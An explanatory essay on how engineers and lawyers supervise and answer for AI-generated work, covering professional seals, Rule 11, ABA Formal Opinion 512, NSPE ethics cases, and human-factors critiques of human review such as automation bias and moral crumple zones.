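# Human oversight of AI in engineering and legal practice, and whether some AI risks are inherent

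## How engineers and lawyers answer for work they did not do themselves

Human oversight of AI in engineering and law means that a professional directs, checks and answers for what software has drafted, calculated or done. Most of the rules that govern it are older than the software. A bridge design or a large lawsuit is too much work for one person, so engineers have long relied on junior colleagues and drafters, and lawyers on associates, paralegals and outside firms. Both professions allow the work to be shared but hold a named person responsible for it, whom a licensing board, a court or an injured client can pursue. They differ in what they require of that person, and the difference matters a good deal when a machine takes the junior colleague's place.

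### The engineer's seal and responsible charge

Each American state licenses engineers separately, and a licence from one state does not carry over to another, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The usual path to a licence, according to the American Society of Plumbing Engineers (ASPE), is an accredited degree, two examinations and at least four years of practice under an experienced licensed engineer. Licensed engineers receive a seal, a stamp they put on drawings, specifications and reports to attest that they controlled the work behind them. NSPE's code of ethics, quoted in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, forbids engineers to sign any plan "not prepared under their direction and control".

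The duty behind the seal is called responsible charge. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes a model licensing law for the states, defines it as "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* says the engineer takes an active part from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions personally or has authority over the people who make them. It also says, in a sentence that bears directly on AI, that an engineer who reviews documents only "after preparation", and took no part in designing or developing what they show, has not been in responsible charge. Engineers call sealing other people's finished plans "plan-stamping", and NSPE calls it unethical.

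According to the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024), state laws typically require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of all work that the statute defines as professional practice, at every stage of a project, even though only some documents need a seal.

NSPE is a membership society whose statements do not have the force of law, but the state boards' rules do, and they set similar requirements. Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge*, the engineer must set the method of the work and its quality controls, talk to clients, review designs and calculations, correct errors and change documents. For North Carolina, *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation by an officer of the state board, lists the authority to review, change, reject or approve work both in progress and at the end. The engineer must also be able to answer questions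 about the decisions and must keep the calculations and other records. Because the engineer must demonstrate responsible charge, someone who directed the work but kept no record of it may still be in difficulty.

None of this requires the engineer to draw every line. In 1990 NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on professional ethics, found that an engineer could ethically seal documents made with a computer-assisted drafting system, whether the engineer or others under the engineer's direction had prepared them. North Carolina once let engineers take responsible charge only of their own employees' work. *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024) describes the amendment that loosened this restriction from May 2024. NSPE's code also lets one engineer coordinate and seal an entire large project, provided that the engineers who prepared each technical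 segment seal their own.

Dividing the work in this way can leave a gap in responsibility. A review published by the State of Minnesota describes a structure with precast concrete parts. The main engineer had taken responsibility only up to the tops of the footings and of the piers that carried the precast members, and the manufacturer's engineer only for the precast components. Both had put these limits in writing, but nobody was in responsible charge of the structure as a whole. The parties closed the gap quickly once reviewers found it.

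Much engineering falls outside this system. State laws exempt some individuals and organisations from licensing, and in *Industrial Exemptions*, NSPE calls on the states to end these exemptions. Most software engineers, including those who build AI tools, hold no licence and do not seal their work. Britain has no general licence to practise engineering.

### The lawyer's signature and the duty to supervise

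Lawyers take responsibility for a document by signing it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in the US federal trial courts, requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. Richmond (2025) explains in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that a lawyer who signs certifies a belief, formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the paper serves no improper purpose, that existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it supports the legal contentions, and that the factual contentions have evidence behind them or probably will. The lawyer cannot hand this duty to a colleague. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court read the signature as a statement by the lawyer "that he personally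 has applied his own judgment".

A court that finds a violation may impose a sanction but does not have to. Sanctions range from a fine or payment of the opponent's legal fees to dismissal of the case, and the rule limits them to what will deter a repetition. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. The lawyer gets no such grace period if the judge raises the matter unprompted, so some federal appeals courts require proof of bad faith before upholding a sanction in those cases, while others apply the ordinary test of reasonableness.

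Richmond traces the lawyer's signature to English equity practice in the time of Thomas More, when it certified little more than proper form. The idea that it certified good grounds for the suit seems to have come in the 1800s. Richmond also complains that lawyers too often sign by rote, though he gives no count. His complaint is about lawyers' habits in general and does not depend on AI.

Rule 11 covers only court papers. For the rest of a lawyer's work, the main texts on supervision are two of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts and the states adopt with variations. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers. Under North Dakota's version, *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (North Dakota Courts, 2006), partners must make "reasonable efforts" to see that the firm has measures to keep all its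 lawyers within the rules, and direct supervisors must make the same effort for each lawyer they supervise. A lawyer who orders a colleague's violation, or knowingly ratifies it, is personally responsible for it. Under the Ohio Rules of Professional Conduct (*Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 5.1*), a lawyer otherwise faces no discipline for what a partner or subordinate did, and other law governs civil liability.

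Rule 5.3 extends the supervision duty to people who are not lawyers. Under the comments in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015), lawyers should instruct and supervise their assistants in a way that accounts for the assistants' lack of legal training and the fact that they face no professional discipline. The comments also cover outside services, such as a company that manages documents or an internet service that stores client files. How much effort is reasonable for these services depends on factors including the provider's experience and reputation, the nature of the service and the terms that protect client information. In 2012 the ABA changed "Assistants" to "Assistance" in the rule's title and extended its comments to technology-based services (Meyers and Adler, 2026, *Who supervises the system?*), which gives the rule a basis for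 covering software.

English law relies less on the lawyer's own signature and more on authorisation. A claim or defence carries a statement of truth, and a solicitor who signs it for a client vouches for the client's belief in the facts, not the solicitor's own. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may conduct litigation, and doing so without authorisation is a crime. In September 2025 the High Court held in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* that unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* records the alarm that followed, because ordinary delegation inside law firms now looked as if it might be criminal. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* reports that the case began as a dispute over legal fees, in which a law firm's head of commercial litigation had issued the claim.

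The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in March 2026. *Mazur decision* (Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026) quotes the passage that allows an unauthorised person to carry out the tasks if the authorised individual "retains responsibility" for them. The law then treats the authorised individual as the one who conducts the litigation. Responsibility on paper is not enough, because delegation requires "proper direction, management, supervision and control", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks*. In June the Solicitors Regulation Authority issued guidance that leaves ultimate responsibility with the authorised supervisor, as Hodge Jones & Allen's *A Year Of Litigation About ‘Conduct of Litigation’* reports. The dispute concerned human staff, and whether the same reasoning applies to software is an open question.

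### Checking a draft and directing the work

A lawyer who goes through a stranger's finished brief line by line and corrects it until no objections remain may sign it. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry and personal judgment before the signature, but sets no condition on who wrote the draft. An engineer who reviews and corrects a stranger's finished plans just as thoroughly and then seals them has not exercised responsible charge under NSPE's definition, even if the plans contain no errors, because the engineer was not present when someone else chose the layout, loads and assumptions.

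The difference is probably because a brief states most of its reasoning. An opponent can look up the cases and has good reason to, and the lawyer can often still withdraw a faulty brief. An engineering drawing shows what someone decided but much less about why, and a contractor builds from it.

The contrast is not absolute. Lawyers who hire outside help should give it appropriate directions in advance under Rule 5.3, and the English formula of direction and control sounds rather like responsible charge. Engineers may leave decisions to others as long as they keep authority over those decisions. Still, the contrast gives the two professions different worries about AI. Lawyers worry largely about whether a careful check will catch the tool's errors. Engineers share that worry, but must first consider whether choosing a tool's inputs and steering it amounts to directing the work. According to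 Evans's summary, North Carolina's board requires the licensee to oversee inputs, processes and outputs, and requires that the work be reproducible without the AI.

Licensing boards and bar authorities can discipline professionals who get this wrong, courts can sanction them, and clients or injured third parties can sue them for negligence. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the professional met the standard of care, which is the skill and diligence that a reasonably prudent professional would use in similar circumstances. A lawyer who loses a case, or an engineer whose design disappoints, has breached that standard only if a prudent colleague would have acted differently. Prudent professionals have not yet agreed on how much checking AI output needs.

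### What the tools do, and how closely a person can follow them

By late 2026, engineers use AI tools to draft technical reports and generate preliminary plans with layouts and specifications, and lawyers use them for research and drafting. NSPE's ethics board ruled in Case 24-2 on an engineer who had used AI for both reports and plans, and the ABA issued an ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in 2024. Vendors have since moved on to agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks and choose the next step themselves. Meyers, who runs the law firm Akerman, and Adler, who runs its AI governance, describe systems that take in a new matter, research it and draft the motions. Their account relies partly on announcements from the vendors Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, so it is better evidence of what the products offer than of how well they perform.

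A person can oversee such a system more or less closely. A lawyer may read and approve each output before anyone relies on it, which writers on automation call having a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. For example, an engineer might let a tool work through hundreds of design variants and stop it when the dimensions drift out of range. A person may also oversee the system less closely still, by setting the goals and limits and later reviewing error rates and samples without seeing most of the outputs. A company might handle thousands of routine contracts this way.

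The older duties fit best with approval of each output. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that filing, so a low error rate across other filings does not excuse a false citation in it. An engineer in responsible charge needs authority over work in progress. Close monitoring might meet that requirement, but a quarterly review of statistics hardly could. With agentic systems, it also matters exactly what the person has approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action. For example, a lawyer who approves the text of a motion has not told the system to file it.

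### Hazard, risk and what remains

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", words that are often used interchangeably in ordinary speech. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A research tool's capacity to invent a court case is a hazard. An invented case is a hallucination, the term for a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. The size of the risk to a client depends on how often the tool invents a case, how often the invented case reaches a judge, and how the judge responds.

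Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen safeguards are in place. Suppose one citation in a hundred is false and the firm's checkers catch nine out of ten false ones. One in every thousand citations would then be a false one that the checkers missed.

In the stronger sense at issue for AI tools, a risk is inherent if safeguards can reduce it but not remove it as long as anyone uses the system for the task. The one invented citation in a thousand may not be an inherent risk. Perhaps the firm settled for a cheap safeguard, and a program that looked up every citation in a complete database would bring the number of invented cases close to zero. Misdescriptions of real cases are harder to prevent, because no lookup can settle whether a summary is fair. Even an inherent risk can be avoided if the firm stops using the tool for that task.

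Auditors use "inherent risk" differently, to mean the level of a risk before any controls apply. An auditor would put the inherent risk in the example at one in a hundred, without claiming that any of it is permanent.

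## The view that existing professional duties are enough

Licensing boards, bar associations and courts have mostly responded to AI by pointing to duties that engineers and lawyers already had. The Alabama State Bar states this position most plainly in *Artificial Intelligence Use*, a formal ethics opinion from 2026. The bar wrote that AI "does not create new ethical duties for lawyers" but places old ones, such as competence and supervision, in a new setting.

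Engineering regulators take a similar view. In 2025 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) adopted a position statement under which licensed professionals keep "ultimate responsibility for decisions" and independently check AI output before they use it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors recommends the statement to its licensees in a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which is accompanied by the council's text. The board notes that Idaho has not made the statement law.

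Judges have reasoned similarly. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) describes *Deutsche Bank National Trust Co. v. LeTennier*, a New York appeal in which the defendant's filings cited at least 23 invented cases. The court sanctioned the defendant's lawyer. It held that lawyers may use AI to prepare their papers but must verify facts and citations just as they would without it.

### Why the choice of tool is not supposed to matter

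The argument starts from the client's reliance on the engineer. Someone who hires an engineer to design a retaining wall usually cannot judge the calculations and may never learn which software produced them. The state licenses engineers because people have to rely on them in this way, and that reliance doesn't change when the engineer changes software.

The standard of care works the same way, because a court judges what a prudent professional would have done in the circumstances, and the tool is one of those circumstances. A prudent engineer checks an unfamiliar program more closely than one the firm has used for ten years, so the existing test already requires more checking of an AI tool wherever the tool is less reliable. One strength of this view, which critics sometimes miss, is that the same duty can require very different amounts of work, so nobody has to amend the test when the tools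 change.

Finally, the professional can refuse to sign. An engineer who cannot follow a generated calculation can refuse to seal the drawing, and a lawyer who has not read the cases can refuse to file the brief. A human decision still stands between the software and the public, and the law already attaches consequences to it. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025) describes a New York lawyer who filed invented citations and then argued that he had not understood how the application worked. The court sanctioned him anyway. On this view, the sanction was plainly right because he could have checked the citations or not filed them.

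If all of this holds, responsibility needs no new rule. There are also practical reasons to avoid one. In June 2024 the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) held a workshop on AI for 150 members of architects' licensing boards. Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reports that opinions were divided, but that participants nearly agreed that regulators should not restrict useful technology and that judging particular AI tools is outside NCARB's expertise. A detailed AI rule might also go out of date quickly, and a careless professional could use its checklist as a defence.

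The argument shows who is responsible for an error. But it depends on the professional being able to notice the error before signing, which is a factual question that defining their duties can't settle.

### The groundwater report and the infrastructure plans

The fullest application of the view in engineering is Case 24-2, which NSPE's Board of Ethical Review decided on stated facts. NSPE's *FL PE Matters* (2025) announced it as a new case. Engineer A, an environmental engineer with several years' experience, was to write a report for Client W on an organic compound that had become a contaminant of concern. The report would include an analysis of groundwater data from a site that Engineer A had observed for over a year. Engineer A was also to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

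Engineer A was technically strong but a less confident writer, and had relied on a mentor, Engineer B, to review drafts. Engineer B had just retired, so Engineer A used open-source AI software for the report and an AI drafting tool for the plans. The drafting tool was new to the market, and Engineer A had no experience with it.

For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information, refined the prompts a few times and received a draft. Engineer A then checked the key facts against journal articles, ran phrases through a search engine to check that the text was not copied, and reworded some passages. The report went to the client as a sealed draft, with no mention of AI. The client was satisfied but remarked that it read as if two people had written it, because the introduction was much more polished than the data analysis.

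Engineer A gave the plans much less attention. The engineer entered the client's information, received layouts and specifications, looked them over briefly and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

The Board judged the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject, and the thorough review had kept the document under Engineer A's direction and control. The Board saw no deception in using AI to help with the writing. But Engineer A had not documented the necessary technical citations and had uploaded the client's information without permission. The Board treated the upload as equivalent to putting private data in the public domain. This reasoning is loose, because open-source software has code that anyone may use and change, and a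 firm can often run it on its own computers. Confidentiality depends on whether the data left the firm's control.

The Board held that using an AI drafting tool for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge. Engineer A was not incompetent, but had relied on the generated plans "without proper oversight" in Engineer B's absence. The Board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

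The Board was less consistent about disclosure. In its discussion, it reasoned that because AI had "fundamentally shaped" the documents, disclosure was warranted under the code's duty to give credit for engineering work. In its formal conclusions, it found no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it, and only encouraged engineers to consider disclosure. An engineer who wants a firm answer would probably follow the conclusions, though a cautious one would disclose.

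Case 24-2 is good evidence that an old code can be used to separate acceptable AI use from unacceptable use. The same engineer used AI twice for the same client, and the Board could tell the careful use from the careless one without any provision written for AI. The case is weaker evidence that the duties protect the public, because the client found the faults in the plans, and a client with less technical knowledge might have built from them.

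### From drafting software to a design CD-ROM

The Board drew on two older cases about computers. In the earlier one, Case 90-6 in NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, the Board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting. It also softened a 1986 ruling against the chief engineer of a large firm, who had sealed his staff's plans without checking them in detail because there were too many. Many engineers had protested that this ruling condemned ordinary practice. In Case 90-6 the Board asked only that engineers be competent, direct and control the work, take full responsibility for it and review it "in some detail".

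The Board also worried that engineers might use the software as "a crutch or substitute for judgement". It wrote that an engineer might be tempted to adopt a solution he had neither prepared nor fully understood, because the system had worked well for him before. The Board wrote this in 1990 and already named artificial intelligence as the next step.

In NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, a chemical engineer bought a CD-ROM after receiving an advertisement in the mail. The advertisement said the disc would let an engineer with no design experience specify, design and cost any construction project, even a highway, by pointing and clicking. The engineer then began to offer design and construction services. The Board found this unethical. It wrote that by relying on the disc, the engineer was in effect "self-certifying" a competence that only education and experience could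 give.

Together, the cases set a workable rule. An engineer may use software to do work that the engineer could have done, but may not use it to enter an unfamiliar field. Engineer A followed this rule but still fell short because the software's work lacked direction and review.

The precedents fit today's tools imperfectly. Drafting software mostly drew what engineers had decided, and the CD-ROM was a library of standard designs, whereas a generative tool proposes a layout for a particular site. The Board relaxed its 1986 ruling because, it said, the code must reflect "generally prevailing practices". The same reasoning could lower the standard if engineers under time pressure come to review generated plans less carefully.

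### What the American Bar Association asks of lawyers

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is the central text for lawyers. It interprets the Model Rules and does not bind lawyers directly, though state bars cite it often. Workplace Privacy Report, a legal blog, reads the opinion as concluding that the existing ethical rules are adequate.

On competence, the ABA asks lawyers to maintain a reasonable and current understanding of what their AI tools can and cannot do, but not to become experts. The duty of confidentiality is stricter. Some tools learn from what users enter and might later reveal it to someone else, so a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the client's matter into such a tool. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client has to understand the particular risk.

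The duty of candour towards the court requires lawyers to review AI output, including legal analysis and citations, before they file it, and to correct any false statement they have already made. The duty of supervision requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI, and its supervisors to ensure that lawyers and staff are trained to follow them. The ABA goes further than NSPE's Board on disclosure. Lawyers must tell clients about AI use when asked, and sometimes unprompted, for example when the output will influence a significant decision in the case.

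The rules on fees apply an old principle to the time that AI saves. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes entering information so that a tool can draft a pleading may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours that drafting would once have taken. Lawyers generally may not bill a client for learning to use a tool that they will use for every client.

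The ABA says the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer summarising a large set of long contracts may not need to read every one if the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. Lawyers may also rely more on a tool made for legal work, especially one they know from experience. This approach is sensible, but the ABA did not say how large the test set should be, how many errors are too many, or when a vendor's change to the model calls for a new test.

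State bars have since extended the same duties to newer tools. The Alabama opinion covers both generative and agentic AI, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). California replaced its 2023 guidance with a version that also covers both, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*.

California is also considering changes to the rules themselves. In March 2026 a committee of its State Bar approved proposed amendments to six rules, which cover competence, communication, confidentiality, candour and the two kinds of supervision (Butler, 2026, *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice*). California Courts Newsroom's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reports that the amendments would write specific AI obligations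 into the state's rules for the first time. A duty to verify every output would be stricter than the ABA's sliding scale and could rule out the sampling that the ABA allows for contracts.

Either side can cite the California proposal. The state's Supreme Court had asked for rules that addressed agentic AI, and the committee never used that term and wrote no separate AI rule, according to Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. The committee reasoned that AI sharpens duties lawyers already have. But if those duties were clear enough without changes, it is hard to see why six rules need new text. Other states may face the same choice. A Colorado Supreme Court agenda (2026) lists a report to its rules committee on AI-related amendments elsewhere.

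### Twenty-one interviews in the engineering industry

Engineering firms argue for existing duties on grounds of business risk. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, a trade association, published *Leading Through AI Risk* in August 2026. The report combines a literature review with 21 in-depth interviews. The interviewees came from six groups: engineering firms, public owners of infrastructure, technology vendors, AI consultants, licensing authorities, and insurance and legal professionals.

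The institute sorts the risks of AI into eight domains:

- technical reliability and model risk
- professional liability and the standard of care
- data governance, privacy and intellectual property
- organisation and workforce
- ethics, regulation and reputation
- operations and cybersecurity
- finance and business model
- strategic leadership and governance

Only the first is mainly about whether the output is correct. Nearly all the interviewees acknowledged hallucinations, but very few thought them the profession's greatest concern. They worried more about whether firms had good data, experienced reviewers and quality procedures that worked. A public infrastructure owner did not much mind whether engineers used AI, but did care "whether the answer is right."

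The study claims that liability comes from "poor professional practice", not from AI. According to the legal and insurance professionals, a false output becomes a legal problem only if it influences an engineering decision without proper review. Leaders of engineering firms compared AI with structural-analysis software, whose results engineers have always had to check.

This is close to true by definition as a description of negligence law, because negligence requires a breach of the standard of care. But careful practice may not prevent the harm. If an AI tool makes an error so subtle that a prudent engineer would miss it, the engineer may not be liable in negligence, but the client still has a defective design. The institute expects such errors to matter more as the tools improve, because obvious mistakes will become rarer while plausible ones remain.

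The institute acknowledges that it chose its participants deliberately and that their agreement does not measure opinion across the profession. Many of them also sell, insure or buy the services in question. The study is useful evidence of how informed people in the industry assign responsibility, but it does not test whether their reviewers find errors. Some findings also complicate the claim that nothing has changed. A couple of participants had seen owners add clauses on AI use, disclosure or approval to their contracts. The institute also advises firms that they may one day have to explain why they did not use a particular AI-assisted review, which would mean that the standard of care had changed while its wording stayed the same.

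### Responsible charge of a design generated whole

This view is hardest to defend in engineering, where responsible charge requires involvement from conception onwards, so a good check at the end is not enough. A generative tool can take in site data and return layouts and specifications in one pass, and it is not obvious that an engineer can be in responsible charge of a design produced this way.

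In Case 24-2, the Board faulted Engineer A for failing to maintain responsible charge "over the AI tool and its output", which implies that an engineer can maintain it. But Engineer A's review of the plans was cursory, so the case leaves open whether a thorough one would have been enough. The Board's finding on the report suggests that it would, because a careful check had kept an AI-generated draft under Engineer A's direction and control. The definition of responsible charge that the Board quoted suggests the opposite. Perhaps the two can be reconciled, since Engineer A knew the site and subject of the report and the software mostly helped with the writing, whereas the software determined the layout in the plans.

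The Board expects engineers to oversee AI as they would an engineering intern. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets guidelines and limits for the solution, challenges the intern's recommendations, and accepts the result only after understanding it and confirming that it meets professional standards.

Comparing AI to an intern works well for authority and blame. An intern has no licence and makes mistakes, and the engineer who seals the work is responsible for it even without having drawn every line. An engineer who sets the loads, materials and safety criteria, rejects several AI-generated layouts and reworks another has done much of what a good supervisor does.

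The comparison with an intern works less well for how the supervisor comes to understand the design. An intern can usually recall why they put a valve where it is. A language model can also give a reason, but that reason may not match the process that produced the layout. An intern also works over days and brings back half-finished drawings, so the engineer has chances to redirect the work. North Carolina's requirement of authority over work in progress depends on such chances, and a tool that produces the whole design in one pass offers few of them.

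Interns often know when a task is beyond them and ask for help, but nothing in the facts of Case 24-2 suggests that the drafting tool warned Engineer A about the missing safety features. An engineer also learns over months what a particular intern can be trusted with, while a vendor may change an AI model between projects.

The Oregon State Bar has declined to treat AI agents that handle the first contact with prospective clients as assistants. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the bar applied the rule on nonlawyer assistance, but asked lawyers to supervise the company that provides the service. The company can answer a lawyer's questions and accept contract terms, but the lawyer then oversees the conversations largely through the company.

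The closest engineering precedents involve designs by other people. In NSPE's *Signing and Sealing of Documents*, a contractor had laid out a fire sprinkler system without an engineer, then asked a well-qualified one to review and seal it. The Board said the engineer should decline and offer instead to start the design over, evaluate the hazards and the ways to protect against them, and then let the contractor prepare the layout from that design. In Case 19-11, which the Board cited in a later NSPE opinion, an engineer had sealed an alarm manufacturer's plans after changing a panel and designing a connection to existing equipment. That engineer also lacked responsible charge, because he or she had taken no part in the initial design.

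NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* concerns a public agency that had chosen the repair method for each stretch of its underground utility lines. The agency hired a firm to draw the plans but did not give it the data on the lines' condition, then asked the firm to seal the drawings. The Board found that sealing would be unethical because the firm's engineer had reviewed the drawings but made none of the design decisions.

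An engineer with an AI tool is in a stronger position than any of these three, since the engineer normally has the data and can change or discard anything the tool produces. But someone who enters the site data, receives finished plans and checks them well is still uncomfortably close to the position of the engineer with the sprinkler layout. The precedents suggest that the engineer can be in responsible charge by settling the design concept and the safety criteria before the tool runs, then examining its important choices closely enough to adopt each as the engineer's own. If the tool also chose the concept, the engineer should start again. This work may use up much of the time the tool saves.

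Regulators seem unsure that the present wording is enough. NCARB plans to reassess whether responsible control, its standard for architects, suits AI tools, and NCEES asks its member boards to develop specific guidelines or rules. NSPE goes further in its position statement on AI, asking that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety meet the standards of professional licensure. Most of those people hold no licence today, so NSPE is asking for new duties for toolmakers in addition to the existing duties of engineers who use the tools.

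## The view that human review is a weak safeguard

The duties described so far depend on a competent person seeing what is wrong with a tool's output and stopping it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, doubted long before generative AI that people could do this reliably, and some legal scholars now share the doubt. In their view, a person at the end of an automated process often cannot do the job, and the person's presence can hide who is really responsible when something goes wrong. The criticism extends to careful professionals, who would also miss errors in a badly designed role.

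### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in automated industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, with the easy parts gone and little support for the people who do the rest.

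The operators' main job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. After years of watching, an experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner, just when a fault calls for better than average skill. Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Law and engineering firms whose reviewers learned to draft and calculate before AI tools arrived could be in the same position.

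Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to step in lacks this feel for the process, and so does an engineer who receives a finished layout without having seen the alternatives the tool discarded.

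Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants sometimes made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." The same could happen with a verification record, which lists what the AI contributed, who checked it, against which source and with what result. A reviewer can fill it in without thinking about the answer.

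Bainbridge's most troubling point is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should decide which results to accept.

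Only part of this carries over to professional work. Reading a brief is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly, though it might apply to someone who monitors an agentic system through a long, uneventful run. A lawyer can also check a citation by looking up the case, which takes less skill than writing the brief. The argument is stronger where the check requires the same judgement as the work, as when checking whether a brief has missed the best argument or whether a foundation suits the soil. Bainbridge also advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but language models often do not, because an invented case can look just like a real one.

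Bainbridge wanted to keep the operators, and suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. If people had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should work by methods and at a speed they could follow, even if that was less efficient. She also noted that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

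### Forty-one policies that rely on a human check

Governments have nevertheless made human review a condition for using algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

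Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An official who rubber-stamps every output satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, because people tend to reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. Policies that ask for meaningful input do not define it precisely, and the explanations they recommend can make people trust a wrong answer more. Training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own knowledge or a check would have shown it to be wrong.

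Green also cites some evidence that human review can help. In a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Many of the systems he discusses predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. An official cannot check such a prediction when making a decision, whereas a lawyer can look up a quotation. His survey is therefore better evidence about human review of judgements that nobody can check at the time than about review of errors that can be found by checking a source.

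Green's second criticism, which does not depend on how many errors people catch, is that a promise of human review makes a doubtful system look safe to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough for that purpose, and a judge's discretion does not make it any better. His argument applies less strongly to a drafting tool, which can save time without changing any decision.

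Human review can also shift blame. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers' procedure. The police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

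Green proposes keeping human oversight but no longer treating it as sufficient. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in a written report, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report. A private firm has no equivalent public to approve its plans, but it could still test whether its reviewers catch errors before relying on their review.

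### Who took the blame at Three Mile Island

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this kind of blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little real control over, and so protects the system and the people who built it.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water drained away. The backup supply failed too, because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed their position.

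The operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level either, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had directed workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had built a control room that did not show the operators what they needed to know.

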